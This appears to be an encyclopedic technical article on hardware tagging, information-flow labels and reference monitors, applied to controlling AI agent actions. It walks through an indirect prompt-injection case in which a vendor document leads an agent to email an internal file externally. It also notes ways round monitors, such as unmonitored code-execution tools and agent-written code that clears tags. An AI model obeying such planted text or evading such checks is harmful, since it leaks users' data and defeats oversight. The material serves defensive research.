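# Hardware-enforced tagging for monitoring and controlling AI agent actions

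## Tags, labels and the agent loop

Hardware-enforced tagging is a computer security technique in which a processor keeps a piece of metadata, called a tag, with each small unit of memory. The processor updates the tags as programs run and blocks any instruction that would break a rule about them. A tag might record that a number came from the network or that it is secret. Engineers have mostly used these tags against attacks in which outside input takes control of an ordinary program.

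An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as reading a file or sending an email. Agents have a version of the same problem, since outside text can steer their actions. Tags, or software that does a similar job on larger pieces of data, might therefore control which actions an agent may take and where its data may go. Whether this works depends on how much of the important information about an email is preserved when a computer splits it into small units of memory, and on how much of the data's history can still be traced after a language model processes it.

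### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so to turn one into an agent, a developer wraps it in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of this loop. The software first gives the model descriptions of the available tools and its context, which is all the text the model has to work from when it produces its next output. A tool is a function, such as one that reads a file. The model then produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with certain arguments. Both are strings of text, and the software tells them apart by their format. If the output is a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces an answer.

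The context is a list of messages, each with a role. A system message from the developer comes first, then a user message with the task, then assistant messages (the model's own output) alternating with tool messages (the results). But the software joins the list into one string before the model reads it, so the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page end up in the same text.

The model can only request actions, and the surrounding software decides whether to run them. A monitor can therefore operate between a request and its execution.

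### Prompt injection, and an example

In an indirect prompt injection, an adversary places instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a document or a website, and the model acts on them as if they had come from the user. The adversary needs no access to the agent. Costa and colleagues assume only that the adversary can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls. With these abilities, an attacker may be able to extract confidential data, misuse powers that the user has delegated to the agent, or increase costs by making the agent take unnecessary steps. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, or filter its inputs and outputs, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

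Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give a small example that is useful for comparing defences. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and to email the summary back to the user. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The run that goes wrong has seven events:

- v0: a system message configures the agent.
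- v1: the user asks for the summary.
- v2: the agent calls `read_file` on the vendor's document.
- v3: the file system returns the document, with the instruction inside it.
- v4: the agent calls `read_file` on a sensitive internal file.
- v5: the file system returns the contents of that file.
- v6: the agent attempts to call `send_email` with an external recipient.

Only v6 would cause harm outside the system, and a monitor can still block it. The monitor cannot decide by the tool's name, because the user asked for an email and the agent needs `send_email` to finish the job. The same call is harmless when its contents depend only on public information. The call at v6 is harmful because of its history (an untrusted document, then a sensitive file) combined with its destination.

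### Words, tags and labels

Processors handle memory in words, which are fixed-size units of 64 bits on most current machines. A 64-bit word holds eight characters of plain English, so a vendor's 4,000-character document takes up 500 memory words. A tag is metadata that the hardware attaches to a word and that ordinary code cannot read or change directly.

*A Brief Review on Some Architectures Providing Support for DIFT* (Jahanshahi, 2019) describes three steps in hardware-supported dynamic information flow tracking (DIFT), which follows data through a program as it runs. First, trusted software marks data as it arrives from a risky channel. The processor then passes the marks on, so when it adds two numbers and either one is marked, it marks the sum too. Finally, the processor checks for unsafe uses and raises an exception if, for example, a marked word is about to be used as the address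 of the next instruction. A mark that spreads this way is usually called taint.

Some designs tag each byte with a single bit. Others tag each word with four bits, so that four policies can run at once. The PUMP, a programmable unit for processing tags, gives every word a tag as large as a memory pointer, so that the tag can refer to a record of any size. One bit per byte increases memory use by 12.5 per cent, and a pointer-sized tag on every word roughly doubles it before any compression.

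A label does the same job as a hardware tag, but in software and on a larger unit such as a message, a variable or a file. Costa and colleagues label an agent's messages and the results of its tools. Labels are much closer to the things a user cares about, but they are coarse. If software puts one label on a whole message, a single sentence of outside text makes the entire message untrusted. Word tags are finer, but a single word does not show which email, if any, it belongs to. Labels also depend on the software that maintains them, whereas a bug in an application does not by itself let the application rewrite hardware tags.

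A provenance label records where data came from, such as "from the vendor's document", and a type label records what kind of data it is, such as "a yes/no answer". The same piece of data can have both. Suppose the agent needs to know whether the vendor's document mentions a delivery date, and a separate model that can answer only yes or no reads the document and returns "yes". The answer is untrusted because the vendor controls the text behind it, but it gives the vendor only one bit of influence over what happens next, which is far less dangerous than a paragraph of free text.

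Provenance in this sense is about influence, the relation to track when blocking an attack. Influence is easy to confuse with evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, because a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They also observe that citation researchers treat a retrieved passage as evidence, while security researchers treat the same passage as a source of taint.

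### Combining labels

A monitor needs a rule for data that comes from several sources. The standard rule goes back to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which orders security classes so that information may flow from a lower class to a higher one but never back down. It also requires any two classes to have a join, the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. A finite order with joins and a lowest class forms a lattice.

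The simplest useful lattice for an agent has four labels, because data is either public or secret and either trusted or untrusted. The labels are ordered by how much they restrict the use of data. Secret is more restrictive than public because secret data may go to fewer places, and untrusted is more restrictive than trusted because untrusted data may influence fewer decisions. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with the observation that integrity mirrors confidentiality. Confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from flowing from the wrong sources.

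The label (trusted, public) sits at the bottom and (untrusted, secret) at the top. The other two labels are in the middle, and data may not flow between them.

Now suppose that the user's request in the example is trusted and public, the vendor's document untrusted and public, and the internal file trusted and secret. Writing ⊔ for the join, the context after v3 has the label

(trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, public)

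and after v5 it has

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret).

The second result is more restrictive than either of its input labels. Neither the document nor the file has the top label on its own, and v6 is dangerous because it combines them.

Denning argued that the join must be at least as high as both inputs. If the sum of *a* and *b* could flow somewhere that *a* could not, a program could set *b* to zero, add it to *a*, and send *a* there anyway. The join must also be the *least* such class. If *a* and *b* may each flow into some object separately, a program can copy them there and then combine them, so it would be inconsistent to forbid the combination. Denning also showed that when every operation respects the order, any sequence of them does too, which is important for hardware because it handles one instruction at a time.

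The same construction works with richer labels. Costa and colleagues use as a label the set of people who may read a piece of data. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read text drawn from both, so the join is the intersection of the two sets.

Joins can raise a label but never lower it. Once the context has reached (untrusted, secret), anything the model writes from it gets the same label, even the summary the user wanted, unless the software can tell which parts of the context mattered. Sabelfeld and Myers call this upward drift label creep. A rule that refused every email with the top label would block both the attack and the user's task. Blocking harmless work because taint has spread too far is called over-tainting, and limiting it is a large part of making a safe monitor usable.

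### Explicit and implicit flow

So far data has moved by copying or arithmetic. Let *a* be secret and *b* public, and take this program:

```
t = a
b = t
```

The secret passes through *t* into *b*. This is an explicit flow, and a tag that follows each copy will catch it. The next program, which adapts an example of Denning's, never copies *a* anywhere:

```
b = 1
if a == 0: b = 0
```

Yet anyone who can read *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was zero. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through a decision that depends on the secret. Implicit flows are hard to track. If *a* is 5, for example, the assignment in the second line never runs, so the tracker has no operation to mark, but *b* still reveals that *a* was not zero.

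Denning describes an early answer, Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that keeps a class for the program counter, the register that holds the position of the next instruction. On entering a branch that depends on *a*, the machine joins the class of *a* into the class of the program counter, and it restores the old class on leaving. An assignment to public *b* inside the branch then breaks the rule, so the machine skips it and *b* ends up as 1 whatever *a* was. Fenton proved that this suffices as long as the class of each variable is fixed. The guarantee fails if classes can change with contents, as they do in most tagging schemes. In that case *b* becomes secret when *a* is zero and stays public when it is not, so an observer who finds a public 1 learns that *a* was not zero.

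One fix is to keep the program counter's class high for the rest of the run, but this brings back label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers favour analysing the program before it runs, because an analysis can examine both branches, while a run-time monitor covers only the branch the program took. Many hardware designs do not address the problem. Jahanshahi reports that two of the tagged processors in the review do not track control dependencies, on the grounds that checking jumps directly can stop the attacks they target.

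Agents also have implicit flows. If an agent emails the vendor only when the quoted price is below a secret budget, receiving the email reveals something about the budget, even if it contains only a polite greeting.

### Noninterference and its exceptions

Noninterference is the property that rules out both kinds of flow. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains that one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs that the second sees later. Rushby's formal version compares two runs of a machine. The first run processes a sequence of actions, and the second processes the same sequence purged of every action by parties who must not influence the observer. The machine is secure if the observer's next output is the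 same in both runs.

For a program with a public input *p* and a secret input *s*, the condition comes out more simply. For every *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s′*,

public output(*p*, *s*) = public output(*p*, *s′*).

The two-line program with the `if` fails the definition because a secret of 0 gives 0 and a secret of 5 gives 1. The definition compares pairs of runs, so watching a single run can't show that a program meets it. This is the deeper reason monitors handle implicit flows poorly.

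It is also very demanding. Costa and colleagues argue that, on an agent, it would effectively forbid any tool call that may write public data after any call that may read secrets. In the example, once the agent had opened the internal file, it could not send anything to anyone outside, even a note to confirm a meeting. The integrity version is no less demanding. It would require that changes in untrusted input never change a trusted output, but a good summary of the vendor's document has to change when the document does.

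Real systems therefore need deliberate exceptions. Declassification makes secret data releasable. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the examples of publishing the average from a secret salary database and checking a password, which leaks a little information even when the check fails, because whoever entered it learns that the guess was wrong. Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity and makes untrusted data trusted, for example after software verifies its digital signature. In the vendor example, a user who approves sending the vendor one figure from the internal file declassifies that figure. A user who checks the vendor's bank details by telephone and then allows the agent to use them in a payment endorses those details.

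Sabelfeld and Sands classify the terms of an exception, or declassification, by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They show what goes wrong if a policy settles one of these and leaves another open. For example, if a rule lets a shop record at most four digits of a card number per purchase but an attacker can choose which four, a handful of purchases will reveal the whole number. For agents, who controls the release matters most, because if text in the vendor's document can trigger the declassification, an attacker can use it to obtain the information the labels were meant to protect. Researchers call a release mechanism robust when an active attacker cannot use it to learn more than a passive observer would.

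### The reference monitor

The component that applies all these rules is modeled on the reference monitor, which checks every access a program makes against a list of what its user may do. The idea dates from a panel that worked for the US Air Force. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), sets three requirements for any implementation.

The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection. It must always run. If the system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can be sure it works in every case. Anderson's example of failure is the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined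 each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended the confinement while most of the operating system ran, and the operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big to verify.

In the second volume of the study, Anderson argues that software checks may be enough for some applications, but that the need to let users run their own programs securely favors hardware checks because they are more efficient.

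An agent meets the three requirements to different degrees. The language model cannot be part of the monitor, because nobody can exhaustively analyse a model with billions of parameters. But a monitor can work without that analysis. Palumbo and colleagues treat the model as a black box that may attempt anything, and their monitor does not depend on why the model attempted a particular email. Tamper-proofing requires, among other things, that no tool let the agent edit the policy or the monitor's process. The requirement that checks always run is harder to meet. A monitor that inspects calls to `send_email` is of little use if the agent also has a tool for running arbitrary code that can reach the network directly.

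Every guarantee also rests on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Anderson assumes working hardware, reliable identification of users and protected communication lines. Palumbo and colleagues trust the code that intercepts actions, the code that records what each event depended on, and the monitor. They also assume that the written policy matches what the user wants. This is a large assumption, and no proof about the monitor can show that it holds.

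### Three questions for a monitor

At v6 the monitor must give a verdict on a proposed email. To do that, it needs information about where the data came from, what kind of data it is, and what the action will do.

Provenance labels answer the first question. In the example, they correctly show that the call depends on the vendor's document and the internal file. However, they record only sources. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can damage integrity without any outside contact, by computing something incorrectly. If a model misreads a price in a trusted file, it will produce a wrong figure whose label still shows a trusted source.

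The answer to the second question determines how much a bad source should count. A policy may reasonably let the email through if only a yes or a no reached it from the vendor's document, but should not if the document supplied free text that could have set the recipient's address.

The third question is about the world outside the data. An agent calls the same function to send a summary to the user and to send a secret file to a stranger. The difference is whether the address belongs to the user who asked. Software that handles tool calls can look that up, but this is harder for a processor, because at its level both emails consist of storing words in a buffer and handing control to the operating system.

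## The PUMP processor and its programmable word tags

To block the email at v6, a processor would need tags that record where each word of the message came from. Early tags were only a few bits wide, too small to hold that information, and engineers fixed their meaning when they designed the circuits. *Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing* (Dhawan, Hriţcu and colleagues, 2015) presents the Programmable Unit for Metadata Processing, or PUMP, as an extension to an ordinary processor. Each word gets a tag as wide as the word itself, and software defines what the tags mean and which rules apply to them.

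### From type tags to taint bits

Many early tags recorded data types. Burroughs mainframes, and later the Lisp machines (computers for running Lisp programs), used a few bits per word for this. IBM used a single bit to mark genuine pointers (memory addresses stored as data). The article *The Talos II, Blackbird POWER9 systems support tagged memory* traces this scheme from the AS/400 of 1988 to its successor, IBM i. The bit stops a program from forging a pointer, but it does not show where data came from.

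Suh, Lee and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking*, used a tag bit for taint instead. Their system marks, tracks and checks data as described in the previous section, with a short table of how each kind of instruction passes the taint on. In simulations, the system slowed programs by 1.1 per cent on average. It used only 1.4 per cent more memory, because neighbouring bytes usually have the same tag and can share one.

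The difficulty was choosing the table. Programs often take a number from outside, check that it is in range, and use it to find an entry in a list. If the taint survives the check, the processor stops harmless programs. Suh and colleagues therefore removed the taint when a program adds an outside number to a trusted pointer, which avoids many false alarms but lets some attacks through. In *Raksha*, Dalton, Kannan and Kozyrakis (2007) found that common Linux software checks its inputs in several ways, and that some comparisons that look like range checks are not. They concluded that no single fixed rule would be right for all of it.

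The Raksha processor gives each 32-bit word four tag bits. Each bit serves a separate policy, and software sets the policy's rules by choosing from options in the hardware. One policy covers SQL injection, in which outside input becomes part of a command to a database. The hardware tracks which characters came from outside and interrupts the program when it is about to send a query. Software then checks whether any of the characters that act as commands came from outside. This is a useful precedent for agents because the hardware tracks where data came from, and software that can interpret the action decides whether to allow it. But the SQL check relies on a grammar that separates commands from data. English lacks one, and a sentence in a vendor's document works as an instruction only if the model follows it.

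Four bits can record that a word came from the network, but not which of a thousand documents it came from.

### The form of a PUMP rule

The PUMP attaches a 64-bit tag to every 64-bit word in memory, in the caches and in the registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. It also tags the program counter. Every rule has the same form:

opcode : (PC, CI, OP1, OP2, MR) ⇒ (PC′, R)

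The opcode is the kind of instruction, such as `add`. The five inputs in the first pair of brackets are all tags:

- PC is the tag on the program counter.
- CI is the tag on the current instruction.
- OP1 and OP2 are the tags on the instruction's operands, the values it works on.
- MR is the tag on the memory location, if the instruction reads or writes one.

A policy's transfer function takes the opcode and the five input tags. It returns either a new tag for the program counter and a tag for the result, or a refusal.

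Most earlier designs computed one output tag from at most two inputs. The PUMP's additional inputs let it express policies that those designs could not. For example, the program counter has a tag, so a policy can record that the program is inside a branch that depends on a secret, as Fenton's Data Mark Machine did. The tag on the instruction lets a policy treat the output of an untrusted library as tainted, whatever data the library worked on.

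### One instruction, step by step

Running the transfer function in software for every instruction would be far too slow. Dalton and colleagues report that software taint trackers slowed unmodified programs by a factor of 3 to 37. The PUMP instead keeps recent results in a small hardware table called the rule cache.

1. The processor fetches the instruction and its operands, each with its tag. If the instruction writes to memory, the processor also reads the tag already at that location, because a rule may depend on what the program is about to overwrite.
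2. The processor looks up the opcode and the input tags in the rule cache, ignoring any tags that this kind of instruction does not use.
3. If the cache contains a matching rule, which is a hit, it supplies the output tags. The processor stores the result with its new tag and loses no time.
4. If the cache has no matching rule, which is a miss, the processor saves the opcode and tags in special registers and switches to the miss handler. This is trusted software that computes the transfer function.
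5. If the policy allows the operation, the handler installs a new rule and the processor runs the instruction again, now with a hit. If the policy forbids it, a fault handler takes over and usually shuts the program down.

The cache never stores refusals, so a forbidden operation always reaches the trusted software.

The PUMP also protects this machinery from the programs it monitors. An ordinary program cannot address a tag, access the handler's code or records, or insert a rule. While the handler runs, the processor ignores the rule cache and applies one built-in rule, which lets the handler use only instructions and data that have a special tag reserved for it.

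Caching limits what a policy can express. Since the processor reuses a cached answer without running the handler, the answer must depend only on the opcode and the tags. For example, a policy that allowed three emails an hour could not keep its count in an ordinary variable. It would have to store the count in a tag or leave the counting to other software.

### Why a tag is as wide as a word

A simple policy can store a small number in the 64-bit tag, such as 0 for data and 1 for code. The tag is also large enough to hold a memory address, so a policy that needs more room can build a record in protected memory and use the record's address as the tag. The record can be any size, so it could list every document that influenced a word.

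During a lookup, the hardware compares only the addresses of these records and never reads their contents. This is fast, but the hardware would treat two identical records at different addresses as different tags and need separate rules for each. The handler therefore checks for an existing record with the same contents before it creates a new one.

Records also allow several policies to run at once. The tag can point to a list with one entry per policy, and on a miss the handler checks the operation against each policy in turn and allows it only if every policy does. Dhawan and colleagues combined four policies. The first keeps code and data apart, and the second restricts jumps to those the program's design allows. The third enforces memory safety by giving every block of memory a "colour" and checking that any pointer into the block has the same colour. The fourth tracks taint, using sets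 of sources as tags.

### A worked addition

Suppose a program adds a price of 700 from a web page to a delivery fee of 50 that the user typed in. Only the taint policy is running, and the program's own code has no taint. The handler has stored the set {network} at address 16 and the set {user} at address 32. The tag 0 stands for the empty set.

The processor looks up `add` with the tags (0, 0, 16, 32, –), where the dash marks an input that addition does not use. The cache has no such rule, so the handler opens the records and takes the union of the sets:

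{} ∪ {network} ∪ {user} = {network, user}

This union is the join from the previous section, since a larger set of sources is more restrictive. No record for the combined set exists yet, so the handler creates one at address 48 and installs the rule

add : (0, 0, 16, 32, –) ⇒ (0, 48)

The processor then repeats the addition and stores 750 with tag 48. In the simulations, a miss under the taint policy took about 500 processor cycles on average.

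A few more additions show when the program has to pay that price again:

| Addition | Operand tags | Rule cache | Tag of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (network) + 50 (user) | 16, 32 | Miss | 48 |
| 900 (network) + 60 (user) | 16, 32 | Hit | 48 |
| 60 (user) + 900 (network) | 32, 16 | Miss, because the order differs | 48 |
| 750 (both) + 10 (user) | 48, 32 | Miss, because the pair is new | 48 |

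The rule applies to tags and not to values, so the second addition hits even though both numbers have changed.

None of these additions breaks a rule, because the taint policy only combines sources at this stage and applies refusals at other instructions. For example, a policy writer could tag a region of memory as "outgoing" and refuse any store that would put a word from the internal file there. The store rule can check this because it receives the tags of both the word and the destination.

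### What the PUMP costs

Dhawan and colleagues measured these overheads by running SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of demanding programs that includes a compiler and several physics simulations, on a simulated 64-bit processor. They recorded the instructions each program executed and replayed the record through a model of the PUMP, using the first billion instructions to fill the caches and measuring the next 500 million. Replaying works because these policies can stop a program but never change what it does. They measured only overhead and relied on earlier research for evidence that the policies block attacks.

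They began with a simple design and then optimised it. With all four policies running, the increases over the same processor without tags were:

| Increase | Simple design | Optimised design |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, average | 50% | 8% |
| Running time, worst program | 780% | about 80% |
| Energy, average | about 220% | about 60% |
| Peak power | 76% | 10% |
| Area of on-chip memory | 190% | 110% |

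In the optimised design, all but two programs slowed down by less than 10 per cent. Much of the improvement came from exploiting repetition in the tags. Neighbouring words usually share a tag (in a compiler, a group of eight words had 1.14 different tags on average), so the processor can transfer the shared tag once. The caches hold only a small part of memory, so 10 to 14 bits are enough to distinguish the tags inside them. Translation tables convert these short tags to full ones. Instructions with identical rules, such as addition and subtraction, share entries in the rule cache. Two extra caches help the miss handler with combined policies and cut the average time to handle a miss from 800 cycles to 80.

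The 110 per cent increase in area is measured over the registers, caches and rule tables, because memory dominates the area of a simple processor. A whole modern chip would not necessarily double in size. The figure excludes main memory, where the optimised design still reserves 128 bytes for every 64 bytes of data. The optimisation reduces tag traffic but not the space tags take up. The design also assumes a processor that runs instructions in order. Many agents run on server processors, which reorder instructions to save time, and the simulations do not show how much overhead tagging would add on those processors.

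### Which programs make the rule cache miss

The two slow programs, GemsFDTD and omnetpp, allocate memory heavily. Under the memory-safety policy each new block gets a new colour, and no rule for a new colour can be in the cache yet. With all four policies running, GemsFDTD used about 2 million tags and 14 million rules, while the two levels of the rule cache hold 1,024 and 4,096 rules. In the simple design, GemsFDTD missed the rule cache once every 200 instructions. The optimised design halved the number of misses and made each one faster to handle, but the program still took almost twice as long as it would without tags.

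Distinct provenance tags could cause the same trouble. Dhawan and colleagues note that 34 sources of taint could in principle form 2³⁴ sets, or about 17 billion, although only 5,000 to 10,000 occur in practice. A monitor used to trace an email back to its sources would give each document its own tag, and an agent may read far more than 34 documents.

The evaluation did not test that case, but PUMP's rule format allows a rough estimate. Copying a single document causes few misses. The vendor's document fills 500 words, and only the first word causes a miss for each new kind of instruction. Combining documents can require far more rules. If a program adds words from any of 1,000 documents to words from any other, it may need 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million rules, even before it combines three documents. The fastest cache also uses 10-bit short tags, so it can distinguish only 1,024 tags at a time.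 When these run out, the processor empties that cache and starts again.

By contrast, the four labels in the previous section form only 16 ordered pairs, which fit easily. A designer must therefore choose between tags that identify each document, which may be slow, and tags that record only "untrusted" or "secret", which are fast but cannot show which document was responsible. The slowdown depends on how often a program combines data from different sources.

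### CoreGuard

The PUMP came out of CRASH, a research programme started in 2010 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Draper, a non-profit engineering company, then developed the idea into a processor called Dover. In *The Dover Architecture* (2016), Sullivan, DeHon and colleagues describe a version in which a separate coprocessor runs the policy software, so that policy code and ordinary programs never share a processor. They list provenance first among the possible kinds of metadata. They had built Dover on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and planned to send the design for a chip with fixed circuits to a factory in June 2017.

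Dover Microsystems, which separated from Draper that year, sells the technology as CoreGuard. It calls the rules micropolicies, after the research term micro-policy, a security policy expressed as tags, a transfer function and a few trusted services. The chipmaker NXP (2018) announced it was working with Dover to introduce CoreGuard in "future platforms", but did not name a chip or give a date. Draper has its own related design, the Inherently Secure Processor, and lists data origins among the metadata it maintains.

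A later demonstration paired CoreGuard with a signal processor from Cadence, a chip-design company. *Dover and Cadence* (McLellan, 2021), a post on Cadence's own blog, describes a policy that lets private data leave the system only after encryption. Only encryption removes the "private" tag, so it acts as a form of declassification. A similar rule could stop an agent from sending the internal file as plain text, but it would not by itself establish that the right person holds the key.

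The claims about speed come from the vendor. McLellan reports that permitted instructions run without any slowdown. In The Next Web's *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (2026), Dover's founder, Jothy Rosenberg, says that CoreGuard checks instructions at the processor's own speed. This is plausible for hits in the rule cache, but the PUMP simulations show that misses can cause significant delays. The trade magazine Electronic Design advises developers to investigate the overhead carefully and warns that misses may matter in systems with strict timing. None of these accounts gives a measurement of the slowdown. The Next Web also reports that government attack exercises validated the technology, but does not give the results.

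Rosenberg also argues that attackers cannot manipulate CoreGuard as they can software, because it is "all fixed in the hardware". The circuits that block an instruction are fixed in hardware, but developers write the policies in software, which are stored in a protected part of ordinary memory. The policy software is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and a mistake in a policy can let an attack through even if the hardware works correctly.

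### CCTAG, a cheaper design

*CCTAG* (Liu, Rong and colleagues, 2025) returned to a design closer to Raksha's. Software chooses from a fixed set of rules, such as "check that the tag in the pointer matches the tag in memory" or "copy the tag along with the data", and the processor has no rule cache or miss handler. Each policy uses its own share of the tag bits, so several can run together. The operating system can also apply different policies to different pages of memory, and two policies can use the same bits if they cover different pages.

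Liu and colleagues built CCTAG on an FPGA by modifying an open-source processor, and ran Linux on it. It needed 6.77 per cent more logic elements and 8.02 per cent more storage elements than the unmodified processor. With several memory protections running together, programs from two SPEC collections slowed down by 4.71 and 7.93 per cent on average. These figures come from working hardware, but they are not directly comparable with the PUMP's. Liu and colleagues counted FPGA elements, while Dhawan and colleagues estimated the area of on-chip memory, and the two teams used different processors and policies.

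The savings require much smaller tags. Liu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which 64 bytes of data share 16 tag bits, or two bits for each 64-bit word. This is enough for the four labels in the previous section, with one bit for "untrusted" and one for "secret". CCTAG can set a bit in the result of an addition if either input has it, which is the join of those labels. But these labels would use all the tag bits on those pages, leaving none to identify a document. CCTAG also follows only explicit flows, so its tags don't record when a decision depends on a secret.

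The way CCTAG sets tags may be a more serious problem for agents. Ordinary programs can use its instructions for changing tags, which is convenient for software libraries. Liu and colleagues consider this safe because such instructions are rare and an attacker would already need control of the program to misuse them. Like Suh and colleagues, they assume a non-malicious program with bugs. An agent that can write and run its own code does not fit this assumption, because its code could include an instruction that clears the tags. On the PUMP, the same code could change a tag only through the rules, so the protection does not depend on who wrote the program.

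## Writing and proving a micro-policy

The PUMP's protection depends on the rules of its policy. A policy has to cover every kind of instruction, so mistakes are easy to make, and one rule that fails to pass on a tag gives an attacker a way to remove it. In *Micro-Policies* (2015), Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues developed a method for stating what a policy should achieve and proving that its rules achieve it. They checked their proofs with Coq (since renamed Rocq), a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions.

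### Three machines for one policy

The method describes the same computer three times, in increasing detail. All three versions run the same small set of instructions (arithmetic, loads, stores, jumps and branches), so a program can run on any of them unchanged.

- The **abstract machine** has no tags. It states the intended behaviour, because the designer leaves every forbidden step out of its definition. A program that attempts one has no next step and stops.
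- The **symbolic machine** has tags and runs the transfer function before every instruction. Its tags are mathematical objects, such as "sealed with key 3", and not patterns of bits.
- The **concrete machine** is a simplified PUMP, with machine words as tags and a rule cache.

Policy designers work mostly on the symbolic machine, where the transfer function has the form

transfer(opcode, PC, CI, OP1, OP2, OP3) = (PC′, R).

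This is the PUMP's rule format with a third operand tag in place of MR. One of the operand tags usually belongs to the value the instruction is about to overwrite, in a register or in memory. If the function gives no output, the machine stops.

A policy can also include monitor services, trusted routines that a program calls by jumping to a fixed address. Services can change tags in ways that ordinary instructions cannot.

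### A taint policy, rule by rule

Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues illustrate the transfer function with one rule of a taint policy, in which the sum of two numbers gets the join of their tags and the program counter keeps its tag. The rule tracks only explicit flows. To catch implicit flows too, a policy must also use the program counter's tag.

*A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) gives a full set of such rules for a machine that keeps its working values on a stack. The table below adapts four of them to a machine with registers. The two tags are public and secret, and *p* is the tag on the program counter. A join (⊔) is secret if any of its inputs is secret.

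| Instruction | Other tags it uses | Allowed | New program counter tag | Tag of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | *a* and *b* on the two numbers | Always | *p* | *a* ⊔ *b* ⊔ *p* |
| Load | *a* on the address, *m* on the word in memory | Always | *p* | *a* ⊔ *m* ⊔ *p* |
| Store | *a* on the address, *v* on the value, *old* on the word it will overwrite | Only if *a* ⊔ *p* is no more restrictive than *old* | *p* | *a* ⊔ *v* ⊔ *p* |
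| Branch | *a* on the number it tests | Always | *a* ⊔ *p* | None |

The load rule includes the address because a program can use a secret number to choose which entry of a public list to read, and the entry then reveals the number. The branch rule records that the program's position now depends on the number it tested. The other rules include *p* because a value computed after a secret test may show which way the test went.

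The original rules for add and load omit *p*. This is safe on the stack machine because a function's working values do not survive its return, but registers keep their contents. The adapted rules also never lower the program counter's tag. If they did, they would have to check a register before an instruction overwrites it, just as the store rule checks memory.

### Catching an implicit flow

Suppose a program compares a vendor's public quote of 700 with a secret budget. It then records the answer in `reply`, a public word that starts at 0 and that the vendor can read later.

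```
1  load budget into r1
2  load quote into r2
3  r3 = (r2 > r1)
4  if r3 is not 0, go to line 6
5  store 1 in reply
6  halt
```

The program never copies the budget into `reply`, but a 1 there would tell the vendor that the budget is at least 700. With a budget of 800, the run goes as follows (the comparison in line 3 uses the same rule as addition):

| Line | Effect | Tag of the result | Program counter tag afterwards |
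|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 = 800 | Secret | Public |
| 2 | r2 = 700 | Public | Public |
| 3 | r3 = 0 | Secret | Public |
| 4 | Continues to line 5 | None | Secret |
| 5 | Refused | None | None |

At line 5, the address and the value 1 are both public, but the program counter's tag is secret. Because the old tag on `reply` is public, the store rule has no output and the machine stops. With a budget of 600, line 4 jumps to the end and the program halts normally. The vendor finds a 0 in `reply` in both cases.

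If the machine allowed the store and tagged `reply` as secret, it would bring back the leak that Fenton's machine has when classes can change. The check in the store rule, known as no-sensitive-upgrade, prevents this, but it also stops programs that would never have shown `reply` to anyone.

A smaller leak remains. One run ends with an error and the other ends normally, so anyone who can see how the program ended still learns whether the budget covers the quote.

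### Sealing, a policy with type tags

The sealing policy uses tags to record what kind of value a word holds. Sealing resembles encryption. A program asks for a new key and uses it to seal a number. After that, any code can copy or store the sealed number, but code must present the same key before it can add the number, compare it or use it as an address.

The policy has three kinds of tag: Data for ordinary words, Key *k* for a key, and Sealed *k* for a word sealed with that key. A price of 700 sealed with key 3 is still the number 700 in memory, now with the tag Sealed 3. The policy does not scramble it. The transfer function simply has no output for instructions that would use it. Two of the rules are:

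add : (•, Data, Data, Data, –) ⇒ (•, Data)

store : (•, Data, Data, *t*, –) ⇒ (•, *t*)

The program counter's tag is always the dot under this policy. The add rule covers only ordinary numbers. The store rule requires an ordinary address but accepts a value with any tag *t*, and it copies both the value and its tag to memory.

Three services implement the rest of the policy. `mkkey` returns a new key, `seal` changes a word's tag from Data to Sealed *k*, and `unseal` changes it back if the caller supplies the matching key. A key is the number 0 with the tag Key *k*, so a program cannot guess a key or build one by arithmetic.

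A program could use this policy to give a plug-in a sealed password, which the plug-in could store and return but never read or compute with. The taint policy would let the plug-in compute with the password and would then track the results.

### Backward refinement

To show that the tags do what the abstract machine describes, Azevedo de Amorim, Dénès and colleagues prove a property called backward refinement. They first define when a state of the lower machine matches a state of the higher one. For sealing, the word 700 with the tag Sealed 3 matches an abstract value "700 sealed with key *k*", where *k* is the abstract counterpart of key 3. Backward refinement then requires the following:

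*If s matches h, and the lower machine can run from s to s′, then the higher machine can run from h to some h′ that matches s′.*

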